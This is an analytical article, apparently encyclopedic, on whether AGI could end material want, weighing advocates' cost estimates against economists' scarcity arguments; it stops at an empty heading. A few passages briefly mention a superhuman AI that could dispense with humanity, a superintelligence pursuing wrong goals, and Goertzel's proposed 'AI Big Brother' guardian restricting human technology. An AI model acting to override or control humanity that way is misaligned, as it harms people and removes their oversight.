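# Whether artificial general intelligence could end material want: the argument and its critics

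## The claim, its premises and its origins

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. In the opening paragraph of *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) write that AGI, "like any technology, carries both risks and rewards". The worst risk they describe is that a machine of superhuman ability could dispense with humanity. A machine well disposed towards people could instead work on scientific and engineering problems that defeat human researchers today, and the benefits could include "a virtual end to material scarcity" through molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products by machines that place molecules precisely.

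Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who did much to popularize the term AGI, and Joel Pitt, his colleague at the company Novamente, wrote their paper about how to make an advanced AGI more likely to act with human benefit in mind, not about economics. They give the end of scarcity half a sentence. Advocates often treat it this way, as an obvious consequence of sufficiently able machines. Taken a little further, the same hope leads to a future in which machines provide food, housing, energy and medicine, and humanity's remaining troubles are psychological. Whether that picture is right depends on several steps that the half-sentence leaves out, and on what scarcity means.

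### What the words mean

The term AGI dates from the early 2000s, when Goertzel wanted a title for a collection of papers on machines that could think as broadly as people do. He says in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ben Goertzel* (2020) that either Shane Legg or Peter Voss, both colleagues, suggested it in an email discussion. After the book came out, another writer told Goertzel about his own earlier use of the term, in an essay from about 1997.

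Goertzel told the research firm Info-Tech that his informal test for AGI is the ability to generalise roughly as well as people can, making leaps beyond what one has learned from teachers or programmers. In another interview, *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, he set the standard at the general intelligence of "a really smart human on their best day". Neither test mentions physical skill, so a machine could pass both and still be unable to lay a brick. This matters here because somebody has to grow, build or carry most of what poor people lack.

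Transhuman AGI is AGI far more capable than any person; many writers call it superintelligence. An AGI of ordinary human ability would add to the supply of skilled workers, perhaps enormously, since software is easy to copy. A transhuman AGI might also invent things that no number of human engineers would have thought of. Goertzel and Pitt mean transhuman AGI when they write about ending scarcity.

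Economists use "scarcity" more broadly than the everyday sense of shortage. A resource is scarce when using it for one purpose means giving up another, and a scarce thing has a price above zero. Tomas Pueyo's newsletter essay *Infinite Intelligence Solves Most Problems* explains the idea with food and air. Buying food leaves less money for other things, while breathing requires no such sacrifice. Food costs money because growing it takes land and fertiliser, which are also scarce. Pueyo holds that most misery comes from scarcity and that intelligence will eliminate most scarcity. The food example suggests how this could happen, since a clever enough producer might find a way to use less of each scarce input or do without it.

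Material want is the lack of goods and services such as food, housing, energy, medicine and transport. Abundance is a state in which everyone can have ample material goods at little or no cost to themselves. It is a weaker condition than the absence of scarcity. An economist would call tap water in a rich city scarce, because it has a price and water that goes on lawns cannot also go to farms, but hardly anyone there goes thirsty.

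How much counts as ample depends on what people need. In a 1930 essay forecasting that humanity might solve its economic problem within a hundred years, John Maynard Keynes divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever others have, and relative ones, which they satisfy only by having more than others. Food is an absolute need, while the wish for the best house on the street is a relative one that even AGI could not satisfy for every household. Economists call such a house a positional good because its worth depends on others not having it. The claim that AGI could end material want therefore makes sense only for absolute needs.

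### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. AGI can do all the work that people do, research and physical labour included.
2. Nearly everything people need therefore becomes very cheap to make.
3. The output reaches everyone.
4. People can then fill their material wants.
5. What still troubles them after that lies in their minds.

To these one has to add a separate condition, that AGI arrives without catastrophe.

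The step from premise 1 to premise 2 depends on wages. The price of a loaf of bread covers the pay of a farmer, a miller, a driver and a baker, plus the cost of their machines and fuel, which in turn includes the pay of the people who produced them. If AGI and its robots did all of this work for little more than the cost of their upkeep and power, wage costs would fall at every stage. If they also did the research, each loaf might take less energy and material. Payments for land, and for anything else that nobody can make more of, would not fall in this way, so the premise is worded as "nearly everything" becoming "very cheap" rather than "everything" becoming "free".

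The economist Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, expects progress towards AGI to diminish the role of labour and bring "unprecedented productivity gains". In the same sentence he raises concerns about lost jobs and the distribution of income, which bear on premise 3. The first two premises do not guarantee that premise 3 holds. Most adults now get their share of what the economy produces by earning wages or living with someone who does. Premise 1, in its strongest form, removes those wages and with them the usual way premise 3 comes true.

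Premise 4 follows from the two before it, provided that "wants" means absolute needs. Premise 5 does not follow from the earlier premises. Meeting everyone's material needs would remove one class of troubles, but it remains to be shown that all the others are psychological. Someone whose brother has died in a war, or whose government jails people for their opinions, has a trouble that is neither a shortage of goods nor a disorder of his own mind. To defend premise 5, an advocate would have to argue that such troubles are ultimately caused either by want (states fight over resources, perhaps) or by somebody's mind (rulers are cruel because of how they think). Both arguments have some merit, but they are extra claims and need their own support.

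The condition about catastrophe is separate from the five premises because a person can accept all of them and still think that nobody should build the machine. The worry is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Advocates usually accept that this risk exists. Goertzel and Pitt think that nobody can guarantee a friendly AGI. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), from the same year, starts with the two men's points of agreement. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety, includes among them that humans are "on a risky course in general".

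### Why ending poverty takes less than ending scarcity

Suppose that a basket of basic food, shelter, power and medicine costs $1,000 per person per year, and that the poorest people have $300 a year. Their want ends if the cost falls to $300, their income rises to $1,000, or the two meet in between. None of these outcomes requires the basket to be free. If it cost $250, the poorest person could buy all of it and have $50 left, but farmland would still be scarce and somebody would still have to decide whether a field should grow wheat or hold solar panels. Poverty in this sense ends when the lowest income in the world covers the cost of the basket, even though scarcity continues as long as anything has a price.

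A proof that scarcity can never end would not refute premise 4. The premise also doesn't follow from showing that the basket will cost $250, because a person who has lost a wage and has no other income cannot pay that amount.

Advocates sometimes make the weaker claim and sometimes the stronger one. The phrase "virtual end to material scarcity" is already hedged. Goertzel (2010) is more careful in a blog post, *Will Decreasing Scarcity Allow us to Approach an Optimal (Meta-)Society?*, where he writes that molecular nanotechnology "may dramatically reduce material scarcity, at least on the scale interesting to humans". The qualification about scale is sensible because billions of people need only a finite amount of food and shelter, even if a civilisation of machines might always have a use for more energy.

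More recent versions of the claim vary in the same way. The economist Betsey Stevenson collects several in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*. She cites Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as hoping that all of humanity could live better than people in the wealthiest nations do. She attributes the phrase "radical abundance" to Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and notes that the boldest promises extend to "no scarcity". Amodei's hope could come true, and poverty could disappear, even if almost everything still had a price.

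### Where the idea came from

The physicist Gerald Feinberg set out most of the elements of the argument in *The Prometheus Project* (1968). Goertzel came across the book as a boy in the 1970s, and as he retells it on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Feinberg predicted that within a few decades humanity would create superhuman thinking machines, molecular nanotechnology and human immortality. (The vocabulary is Goertzel's; the word "nanotechnology" did not exist in 1968.) Feinberg asked whether to use such power to expand human consciousness or to consume more. He wanted the whole world to answer, and proposed that the United Nations send people to the remotest villages to explain the choice and let everyone vote on it. Nothing came of the proposal, but the question still bears on premise 5. Feinberg assumed that once people had the power, the hard part would be deciding what was worth wanting, which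 could be difficult even for people in perfect mental health.

The idea that machines might take over invention is slightly older. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even cleverer machines, so the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make. According to Big Think's summary of one of his talks, Goertzel likewise holds that human-level AGI would be the last invention "of necessity", but adds that people would keep creating and inventing anyway.

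Good described a machine that could think, but not how it would manufacture goods. K. Eric Drexler proposed a way in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the first book-length account of molecular manufacturing. Coal and diamond are the same element in different arrangements, and Drexler argued that much of the difference between cheap and precious things is likewise in how their atoms are arranged. A machine that could place atoms in any chosen position could therefore turn cheap materials into precious ones. Whether anyone can build such a machine remains in dispute, but the book explains why later writers so often pair AGI with nanotechnology, with AGI working out the designs and nanotechnology making the goods.

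Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, linked superintelligence to the end of material want in a 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could eliminate disease, poverty and environmental destruction. He also warned about what such a machine might do if its makers gave it the wrong goals, so the promise already depended on giving it the right ones.

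A year later, Goertzel (2004) described life without want more fully in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*. He uses "Transcension" for the point at which advancing technology fundamentally changes the nature of life and mind, whether quickly or slowly. He weighs two ways of approaching it. In the first, people build an AI that improves itself without limit. In the second, they build a guardian, which he calls a "Singularity Steward" or "AI Big Brother", to keep the human condition roughly as it is and stop anyone from developing dangerous technology. His account of freedom from want describes life under the second approach, which is more cautious but less attractive to him. Careful development would bring cheap power and food and effective medical care. People "liberated from economic need" would live in small city-states with like-minded people, and human growth would turn to safe directions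 such as mathematics, music and art.

Goertzel then says the problem with "this dream" is politics, because some power bloc would most likely build the guardian to serve its own interests. He asks what happens to politics once technology has drastically reduced scarcity, and leaves the question open.

### Whether anyone says that only the mind would be left

The later sections of the 2004 essay cover winning public consent for a Transcension, building ethical principles into an AI's design, and a programme of research to decide between the two approaches. The essay does not claim that the remaining troubles would be psychological.

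Three passages earlier in the essay come close to premise 5. In one, Goertzel writes that dishonesty, violence, paranoia and narrow-mindedness are part of the human condition, that neither education nor social engineering will remove them, and that the only real hope lies in changing the genome or the brain. These are troubles of the mind, but he raises them to explain why people cannot safely hold very powerful technology. He treats them as a danger on the way to plenty and does not predict that they would be the only troubles left after it.

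In another passage he imagines that every mind in the universe chooses to live in its own simulated world, like a private video game. Nobody's wishes conflict, and everyone has the greatest possible choice. He observes that such minds could still spend forever making themselves unhappy and refusing every chance to grow. This is the closest he comes to describing misery amid plenty, but he offers it as an objection to an ethical theory that puts free choice above joy and growth, not as a prediction.

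The remaining passage describes the opposite view, in which madness disappears along with poverty. Goertzel says that the futurist Ray Kurzweil at times seems to picture a world much like the present one, but without "pesky problems like death, disease, poverty and madness".

Goertzel's other writings do not contain the missing statement either. His 2010 blog post sketches a society of many small self-governing groups, which he thinks technology might bring closer by making land and resources less scarce. The difficulties he sees are political. He asks what to do with orphans and outcasts, and what to do about groups that oppress and brainwash their members, and he admits that he saw no solution to the brainwashing. He makes a much broader claim in the 2020 interview, saying that with a benevolent AGI, "all the other problems are solved", and he hopes that AGI could stop people from suffering,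 dying and tormenting themselves mentally. Someone who believes that has no reason to expect problems of the mind to remain.

*A celebration society will emerge as abundance becomes civilizations natural state*, an advocate's essay published by Imagining the Digital Future, predicts that AI-run robots will eliminate most work by taking over the activities people do not wish to perform. The psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy ranks human needs from food and safety up to esteem and self-fulfilment. Even if robots met the lower needs so well that nobody had to worry about them, the higher ones would remain. Belonging and esteem depend on how other people behave as well as on one's own state of mind, and esteem looks much like one of Keynes's relative needs.

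Premise 5 is therefore best treated as a natural extension of what these writers say, not attributed to any particular author. It is also in tension with premise 1. If AGI can do all research, it can do psychiatry and neuroscience, and so can work on depression and paranoia. An advocate who holds both premises has to explain why a machine able to abolish hunger would make no progress on despair.

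Goertzel also complicates premise 4 in the interview by saying that material abundance is to some extent "a subjective perception". He says many Stone Age cultures, without any factories, saw themselves as living in great abundance because they had all the food and water they wanted, a beautiful place to live, and children.

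## The case that AGI could end material want

Cheap machine labour can lower a product's price only by the portion that pays for wages. Advocates think wages make up most of the price once those paid by every supplier are included.

### A truck and its inputs

In *Infinite Intelligence Solves Most Problems*, Pueyo traces a truck's production back until only four things with a price remain: land, raw materials, energy and human work. The assembly plant buys the engine, axles, seats and tyres from other firms. Those firms buy smaller parts, whose makers buy steel, rubber and leather, and the steelworks buys iron ore, a source of carbon and a great deal of energy. People and machines work at every stage, and older trucks carry the goods between stages. Those machines and trucks were themselves produced through similar supply chains.

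He does the same with food, and fertiliser is the most instructive example. Nitrogen comes free from the air, so a farmer who buys nitrogen fertiliser is mainly paying for the energy used to turn it into ammonia. Potassium salts are fairly plentiful, and their price mostly covers the work and energy of mining them. But about 70 per cent of known phosphate rock is in Morocco, and the owner of a deposit can charge for the rock itself as well as for mining it.

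Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same argument about houses in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. If robots built a house on land you already owned, using solar power and materials they dug up on site, the house would cost little more than renting the robots. If other robots had made those robots, the rent would be low too.

### Machines that build machines

The last step in Altman's argument distinguishes AGI from earlier labour-saving machines. A combine harvester replaces farm workers, but its price includes the wages of the people who built it and of those who mined the ore for its steel. The price of a machine that could do all the work in its own supply chain would include almost no wages.

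This requires robots as well as software. Pueyo thinks the software is the hard part, and even says that human work is just intelligence. He argues that machines have long been strong enough for most jobs, and that people still drive, iron and sew because nobody has managed to write those skills as code. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has studied the economics of advanced AI for about twenty years, agrees. He says that robots lack mainly the clever, efficient software to control them, in the 2024 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*.

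Shulman puts the price of an industrial robot at $50,000 to $100,000 and thinks that, with good enough software, one robot could replace several factory workers. Suppose, more cautiously, that a $50,000 robot does the work of one person, runs for 8,000 hours a year and lasts five years. Its work costs $1.25 an hour, excluding power and repairs, compared with perhaps $25 for a human worker. Suppose also that wages along the whole supply chain make up two thirds of the robot's price. Once robots do that work at $1.25 an hour, the next robot costs about $18,000, and its work costs 46 cents an hour. The cost falls to 43 cents with the generation after that and stays there, because almost all of the robot's price is then energy, materials and land.

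On these numbers, robots that build robots cut the cost of labour by about 98 per cent, and nearly all of that reduction comes within two rounds. Reducing the cost further requires designing a robot that lasts longer, works faster or needs less material.

Growth economists describe the change AGI could bring in terms of the inputs a society can increase by reinvesting its output. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) argues that over most of the last 10,000 years these inputs included labour as well as capital and technology, because more output supported more people, who then produced more output. The demographic transition broke this loop in the late nineteenth century, because families no longer had more children as they grew richer. A society can always build more factories, but with a fixed number of workers, each extra factory adds less output. If output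 can also buy more machine workers, the loop starts again, though how fast it could run is disputed.

### A loaf of bread with cheap labour

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. A loaf sells for $4. The baker pays $1.20 in wages, $0.30 for energy, $0.50 in rent for the land under the bakery, and $2.00 for flour, packaging, ovens and vans. Of the money the baker pays suppliers, $1.50 goes to wages, either at those suppliers or at their own suppliers in turn. Labour's total share of the loaf's price is therefore $2.70.

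Suppose labour becomes 99 per cent cheaper, first only in the bakery and then everywhere. The example ignores profits and interest. It also assumes that competition makes every firm pass its savings on to customers, and that the recipe and the prices of energy, materials and land stay the same.

| Part of the price | Baker's accounts, today | Cheap labour in the bakery only | Whole chain, today | Cheap labour along the whole chain |
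| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour | $1.20 | $0.01 | $2.70 | $0.03 |
| Energy | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.35 | $0.35 |
| Materials | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Land | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| Price of the loaf | $4.00 | $2.81 | $4.00 | $1.33 |

Automating the bakery alone cuts the price by 30 per cent, while automating the whole chain cuts it by 67 per cent. The percentage fall in price is labour's share of the price multiplied by the percentage fall in the cost of labour, which for the whole chain is 0.675 × 0.99.

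Shulman uses the same point to explain why computers have not already made everyone rich. Offices once employed people called computers to do arithmetic by hand. Machines now do billions of times as much arithmetic at almost no cost, but the economy did not grow a billionfold, because everything needed alongside the arithmetic stayed as expensive as before. Until recently, computers were like the automated bakery. Shulman expects the gains to grow as AI takes over a larger share of all tasks.

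The example also shows that cheap labour alone can lower prices only so far. If labour were free, the loaf would still cost $1.30. The loaf is a favourable case because wages make up well over half its price. In many rich economies the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, is nearer 50 to 60 per cent. Much of the rest goes to the owners of machines and buildings. Robots could make more of those, which should lower their rents, but that takes longer than cutting a wage bill.

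If the $1,000 basket of necessities had the same cost breakdown as the loaf, cheap labour would reduce its cost to $332, still slightly more than people with $300 a year could afford. If energy and raw materials also became 90 per cent cheaper, the basket would cost $197, which they could afford provided they still had the $300. Land would then account for 70 of the loaf's remaining 79 cents. The argument therefore depends heavily on research to make energy and materials cheaper, as well as on robots to make labour cheaper.

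### Cheaper energy and materials

Advocates mostly argue from history that AGI could end material want. According to Pueyo, people in 1800 had to work five hours to buy an hour of artificial light, and now they have to work less than a second. Light became cheaper partly because energy did and partly because lamps now need less of it. Aluminium was once so precious that royalty used it in place of silver, until chemists found an easy way to extract it. Shulman gives the example of solar panels. Some of the first commercial panels, in the 1950s, cost around $1,800 per watt, and panels now cost about $1 per watt. He adds that miners have so far switched to poorer ores as the rich ones ran out, and that cheap energy makes even poorer ores worth mining.

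Human researchers achieved all this, and advocates expect more of the same, sooner, if AGI could do research and there were millions of copies of it. I think the record supports them on energy, since the sun supplies far more than people use. Some materials are easier to replace than others. Engineers who run short of one metal can often design around it, but crops need phosphorus, so the best that research could do there is to recover it from sewage or poorer rock. Pueyo also imagines changing one element into another once energy costs nothing, and growing food in stacked indoor farms that need little land. Both are physically possible, but they use enormous amounts of energy, so they would come only after energy had become very cheap.

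### How many machine workers each person could have

Shulman's own estimate starts from the human brain, which runs on 20 watts, a fraction of a cent's worth of electricity per hour. Physics must therefore allow a skilled professional's thinking to be done on 20 watts, and Shulman asks what would happen if engineers could match that efficiency.

About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, while humanity uses about 10¹³ watts. Capturing 5 to 10 per cent of that sunlight would give 1 to 2 × 10¹⁶ watts, or at least a million watts for each of 8 billion people. A million watts would run 50,000 artificial brains at 20 watts each, 10,000 human-sized robots at the roughly 100 watts a human body uses, or smaller numbers of both.

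The introduction to the interview describes a more modest version, a team of hundreds of machine "people" for everyone, which is much easier to defend. Three hundred robots at 100 watts each would need 30,000 watts, or 3 per cent of Shulman's million watts. The chips would not have to be as efficient as brains. Shulman thinks that an H100, a widely used AI chip, does roughly as many calculations per second as a brain, though it has less memory. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, 35 times what a brain uses, but a million watts would still power about 1,400 of them. It is an open question whether anyone could, or should, collect so much energy.

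Shulman also puts a value on all this labour. An artificial worker could work around the clock, so at $100 an hour it would do $876,000 worth of work a year. Fifty thousand of them would do about $44 billion worth, which he rounds up to more than $50 billion per person. That figure measures the amount of labour, but Shulman acknowledges that nobody would be that rich, because the price of labour would collapse with so much of it for sale. If energy became a hundred or a thousand times more plentiful and thinking a million times more plentiful, an hour with a lawyer or a doctor would have to become tens of thousands of times cheaper relative to a piece of toast. People would spend their money on whatever had grown least in supply. Shulman's guesses include housing and medicine, on which people already spend more as they get richer.

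The argument does not require superhuman AGI. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objects that extra intelligence may bring diminishing benefits, since the world is so chaotic that even an enormous brain might not be much better at forecasting events decades ahead. Shulman agrees that some things, such as the weather, will stay hard to predict, but says his argument hardly relies on extra intelligence. Japan produces more than Singapore because it has many more people, not because its people are cleverer. Machines only as good as the best human workers could expand the economy in the same way if there were enough of them.

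### Possibilities and dates

The heads of AI companies say both that AI could make everyone rich and that it will do so by a particular date, such as 2036, sometimes in the same interview. A missed deadline can disprove only the claim with a date.

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* mostly describes possibilities for the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of copies. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment. He does not expect it to transform the world overnight, because cells grow at their own speed, some of the data scientists need does not exist yet, chaotic systems stay unpredictable, people change their laws and habits slowly, and the laws of physics are fixed. But he thinks the AI would gradually find ways around many of these obstacles.

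He is less sure about poverty than about medicine, because corruption and weak institutions stand in the way. His "dream scenario", which he says will not happen by default, is growth of 20 per cent a year in the developing world. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years. Ten years is more realistic, since his starting figure of about $2,000 per head would grow to only $5,000 in five years but about $12,400 in ten.

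By January 2026, Amodei was attaching fewer conditions to his growth figures. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) recalls having suggested that sustained growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year may be possible, but no longer mentions that the 20 per cent was a dream scenario for poor countries. He then warns about jobs and concentrated economic power. A simulation by RAND, an American policy research institute, found a much smaller effect. AI that could fully replace workers added an average of 3.8 percentage points a year to growth (median 2.6), compared with AI that only assisted them. RAND assumed that the AI was safe and that firms deployed it successfully, and treated the result as an upper bound. An extra 3.8 points a year would still double an economy relative to its old path in about 19 years, but it is far below Amodei's range.

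Demis Hassabis told Wired in June 2025 that, if everything went well, AGI would bring an era of radical abundance by solving "root-node problems", such as disease and energy supply, on which many other problems depend. He expected the resulting era of human flourishing to begin around 2030. That August he told the Guardian that the change could be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and perhaps ten times faster.

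In his 2021 essay, Altman asked readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. After twenty years, a $1,000 basket of these goods would cost about $1. A loaf of bread with 70 cents' worth of land in its price could not get that cheap, so the example is best read as showing the direction of prices. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027 and that intelligence and energy would become abundant in the 2030s. In November 2026, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Such limits could delay the transhuman AGI that the boldest promises of abundance require.

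Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, makes the most definite prediction. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Musk told The Economist in July that money would be irrelevant by 2036. He reasoned that people want money only to buy goods and services, and that robots and AI will produce more of both than anyone could consume. This prediction goes well beyond ending poverty, since people will need some way to pay for whatever stays scarce. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, answered that it would hold "only if the politics permits this great abundance", which implies that premise 3 is not automatic.

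Musk repeated the forecast through the autumn. In September, according to Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*, he predicted that humanoid robots would bring about an "age of abundance". At a White House meeting on 29 September, according to Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, he called this the most likely outcome and said that everyone in the world could have better medical care than anyone in the room, including himself, had. He also promised a "universal high income", without settling who would pay for it. He had used both phrases in 2023, in a conversation with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. Pavithran (2026), in *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction*, reports his view that saving money is pointless. That is bad advice even for someone who thinks he is probably right, because saving money and not needing it does little harm compared with having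 stopped saving and still needing money in 2036.

Amodei has begun giving dates too. In January, he warned that if current trends continue, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In November, in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock market listing, he predicted that AI would eliminate cancer and Alzheimer's disease within a decade (TechSpot, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*, 2026). A company selling shares has an obvious reason to sound hopeful, but three months earlier he had said that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered on their promises (Constantin, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, 2026).

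In a 2024 interview, Shulman said that the kind of transition he describes would more likely than not begin within twenty years.

### What AI achieved in 2026

Advocates now have much better evidence for the intellectual half of premise 1 than when most of them first made these claims. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In October OpenAI's models had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that result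 in his blog post *The Mathocalypse*.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished physics calculations. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. At Shulman's $100 an hour, an expert's eight-hour day costs $800, so for this one kind of work the cost of labour has already fallen by more than the 99 per cent assumed for the loaf.

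These problems were all well defined, though, and much office work is not. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task.

The results provide even less evidence about physical work. A mathematician can check a proof on a computer and loses only time if it fails. A robot that drops a tray of dough also wastes the dough, and it has to work in a different kitchen in every bakery. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that it is easier to make computers reason like adults than to make them perceive and move like one-year-olds. Proving the Riemann hypothesis does not test Shulman and Pueyo's claim that robots lack only better software, though they may be right.

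*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) reports a survey of 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research such as testing, which in many fields means working by hand with cells, instruments or materials.

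## The case that scarcity would remain

Economists who doubt that AGI would end scarcity expect bottlenecks like the one in scientific testing to appear across the economy. When machines make some things very cheap, people spend their money on things that are still hard or impossible to make.

### Cheap goods still have prices

Korinek thinks "post-scarcity" is a misnomer, because even a very cheap resource would still have a price. If electricity cost a hundredth of what it does today, most households would stop thinking about the price, but a company that wanted to run a million robots would still have to consider it. If electricity were free, such companies would keep using more until none was left for anyone else. Korinek accepts "post-scarcity" as a loose name for a much richer economy, but he prefers "material abundance".

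He makes a similar point about Altman's forecast that prices will halve every two years. Halving prices is equivalent to doubling productivity, so the forecast implies productivity growth of about 41 per cent a year. Even at that astonishing rate, every good would still have a price.

Korinek also imagines telling people in 1800 that their descendants would be 20 times richer. They would have found this inconceivable, and by their standards a rich country today has almost eliminated scarcity. Many people who live in one still feel scarcity, because they have to weigh prices against their income.

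The comparison with 1800 supports the advocates as much as it supports Korinek, because famine has disappeared from Western Europe even though bread still has a price there. To show that material want would persist after AGI, an economist has to find something people need that would stay or become expensive.

### Why spending shifts to what is hard to make

In 1967 the American economist William Baumol explained why some things get more expensive as a country gets richer. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, while a factory worker produces many times as much. When factory wages rise, salons have to raise pay too or lose their staff, so haircuts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Customers still want haircuts, so a growing share of their spending goes to the trade that has improved least. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Farmers, by contrast,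 have become so productive that their share of national output has been falling towards zero.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, models an economy in which people do some tasks and machines do the rest. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, as scanners are for nurses. In one version, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, until people do almost none of them. Even then, the machines' owners get only about a third of all income and workers keep about two thirds, because the machines' products become so cheap that people spend little on them. Growth then depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

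A household budget shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a family spends $1,000 a month, $600 of it on goods that machines will learn to make (food, clothes, appliances) and $400 on things that stay hard to provide. If the first group becomes free and the family keeps buying everything in the same proportions, its old basket costs $400. Its $1,000 then buys two and a half baskets, making it 2.5 times as rich, a large but finite gain. In general, if a share *s* of the budget becomes free, the family is 1/(1 − *s*) times as rich. Charles Jones, who helped develop the model, applies the same reasoning to software, which makes up about 2 per cent of American output. An infinite amount of it would make the country about 2 per cent richer.

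A real family would not keep to fixed proportions. It might take a free course from a machine tutor instead of an expensive one from a person, or move to a larger robot-built house on cheaper land. Economists measure this willingness to switch with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the relative price of the easy goods falls by 1 per cent, the family buys about 0.5 per cent more of them relative to the hard ones. The table holds the elasticity, the family's income and the price of the hard goods constant.

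| Elasticity of substitution | How much richer if the easy goods become 99 per cent cheaper | How much richer if they become free | Share of budget spent on easy goods after the 99 per cent fall (60 per cent before) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 2.46 times | 2.5 times | 1.5 per cent |
| 0.5 | 4.7 times | 6.25 times | 13 per cent |
| 1 | 16 times | no limit | 60 per cent |
| 2 | 60 times | no limit | 99 per cent |

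If the elasticity of substitution between goods that are easy to automate and goods that are hard to automate is below one, the gain from automation has a ceiling, however cheap the easy goods become; if it is one or higher, there is no ceiling. Much of the disagreement between economists and advocates is about which side of one the elasticity is on, and for how long.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily firms substitute capital for labour, well below one, citing an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5. That estimate comes from an economy in which machines could not do most of what workers did, so it may be a poor guide to AGI. In their model every task is a weak link, so total output can never exceed the output of the scarcest task, even if machines perform all the others without limit. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and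 Our Economic Future*, uses computers as a precedent, as Shulman did, and adds that someone still has to decide what to compute.

Jones and Tonetti also simulated the future under two assumptions. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, American growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. Real income cannot be infinite, but the date marks when the model's last weak links disappear. They also found that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines they had, 87 per cent of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. This finding that most growth came from removing bottlenecks is encouraging for advocates, who expect AGI to remove many more.

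Some economists think weak-link models do not really describe AGI. Cunningham's *Taking AGI Literally* defines AGI as AI that can do every task any person can, including physical tasks through a robot. By that definition, AGI has not arrived if a task that still needs a human holds back production. On this view, if a weak-link model predicts slow growth, that amounts to a prediction that AGI will be slow to arrive. That seems right for tasks that need only skill. Baumol's mechanism depends on human wages, so it would no longer apply to haircuts if machines could cut hair.

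Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to the categories economists use. Economists know that population growth does not make workers worthless in the long run, because people keep finding new things for workers to do. They also know that a product usually gets cheaper as factories make more of it. AGI would be both a worker and a product, and Byrnes argues in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* that its market could therefore never settle. Manufacturers would rush to produce more machine labour whenever its price was high, and entrepreneurs would rush to find new uses for it whenever its price was low. The result would be an economy of machines building machines, growing far faster than any on record. He compares it to the growth of humanity from a few thousand people to 8 billion.

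Byrnes may well be right about growth, but his argument does not show that scarcity would end. Each new use for machine labour also requires space for the machines and energy to run them. Cunningham thinks that land, energy and minerals would eventually limit growth, and Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* singles out land and energy. Byrnes doubts that a shortage of any one material would hold machines back for long, because engineers can design around it and the human brain shows that ordinary matter can think. Land is harder to design around, because people want it partly for its location.

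### Rent on what nobody can make

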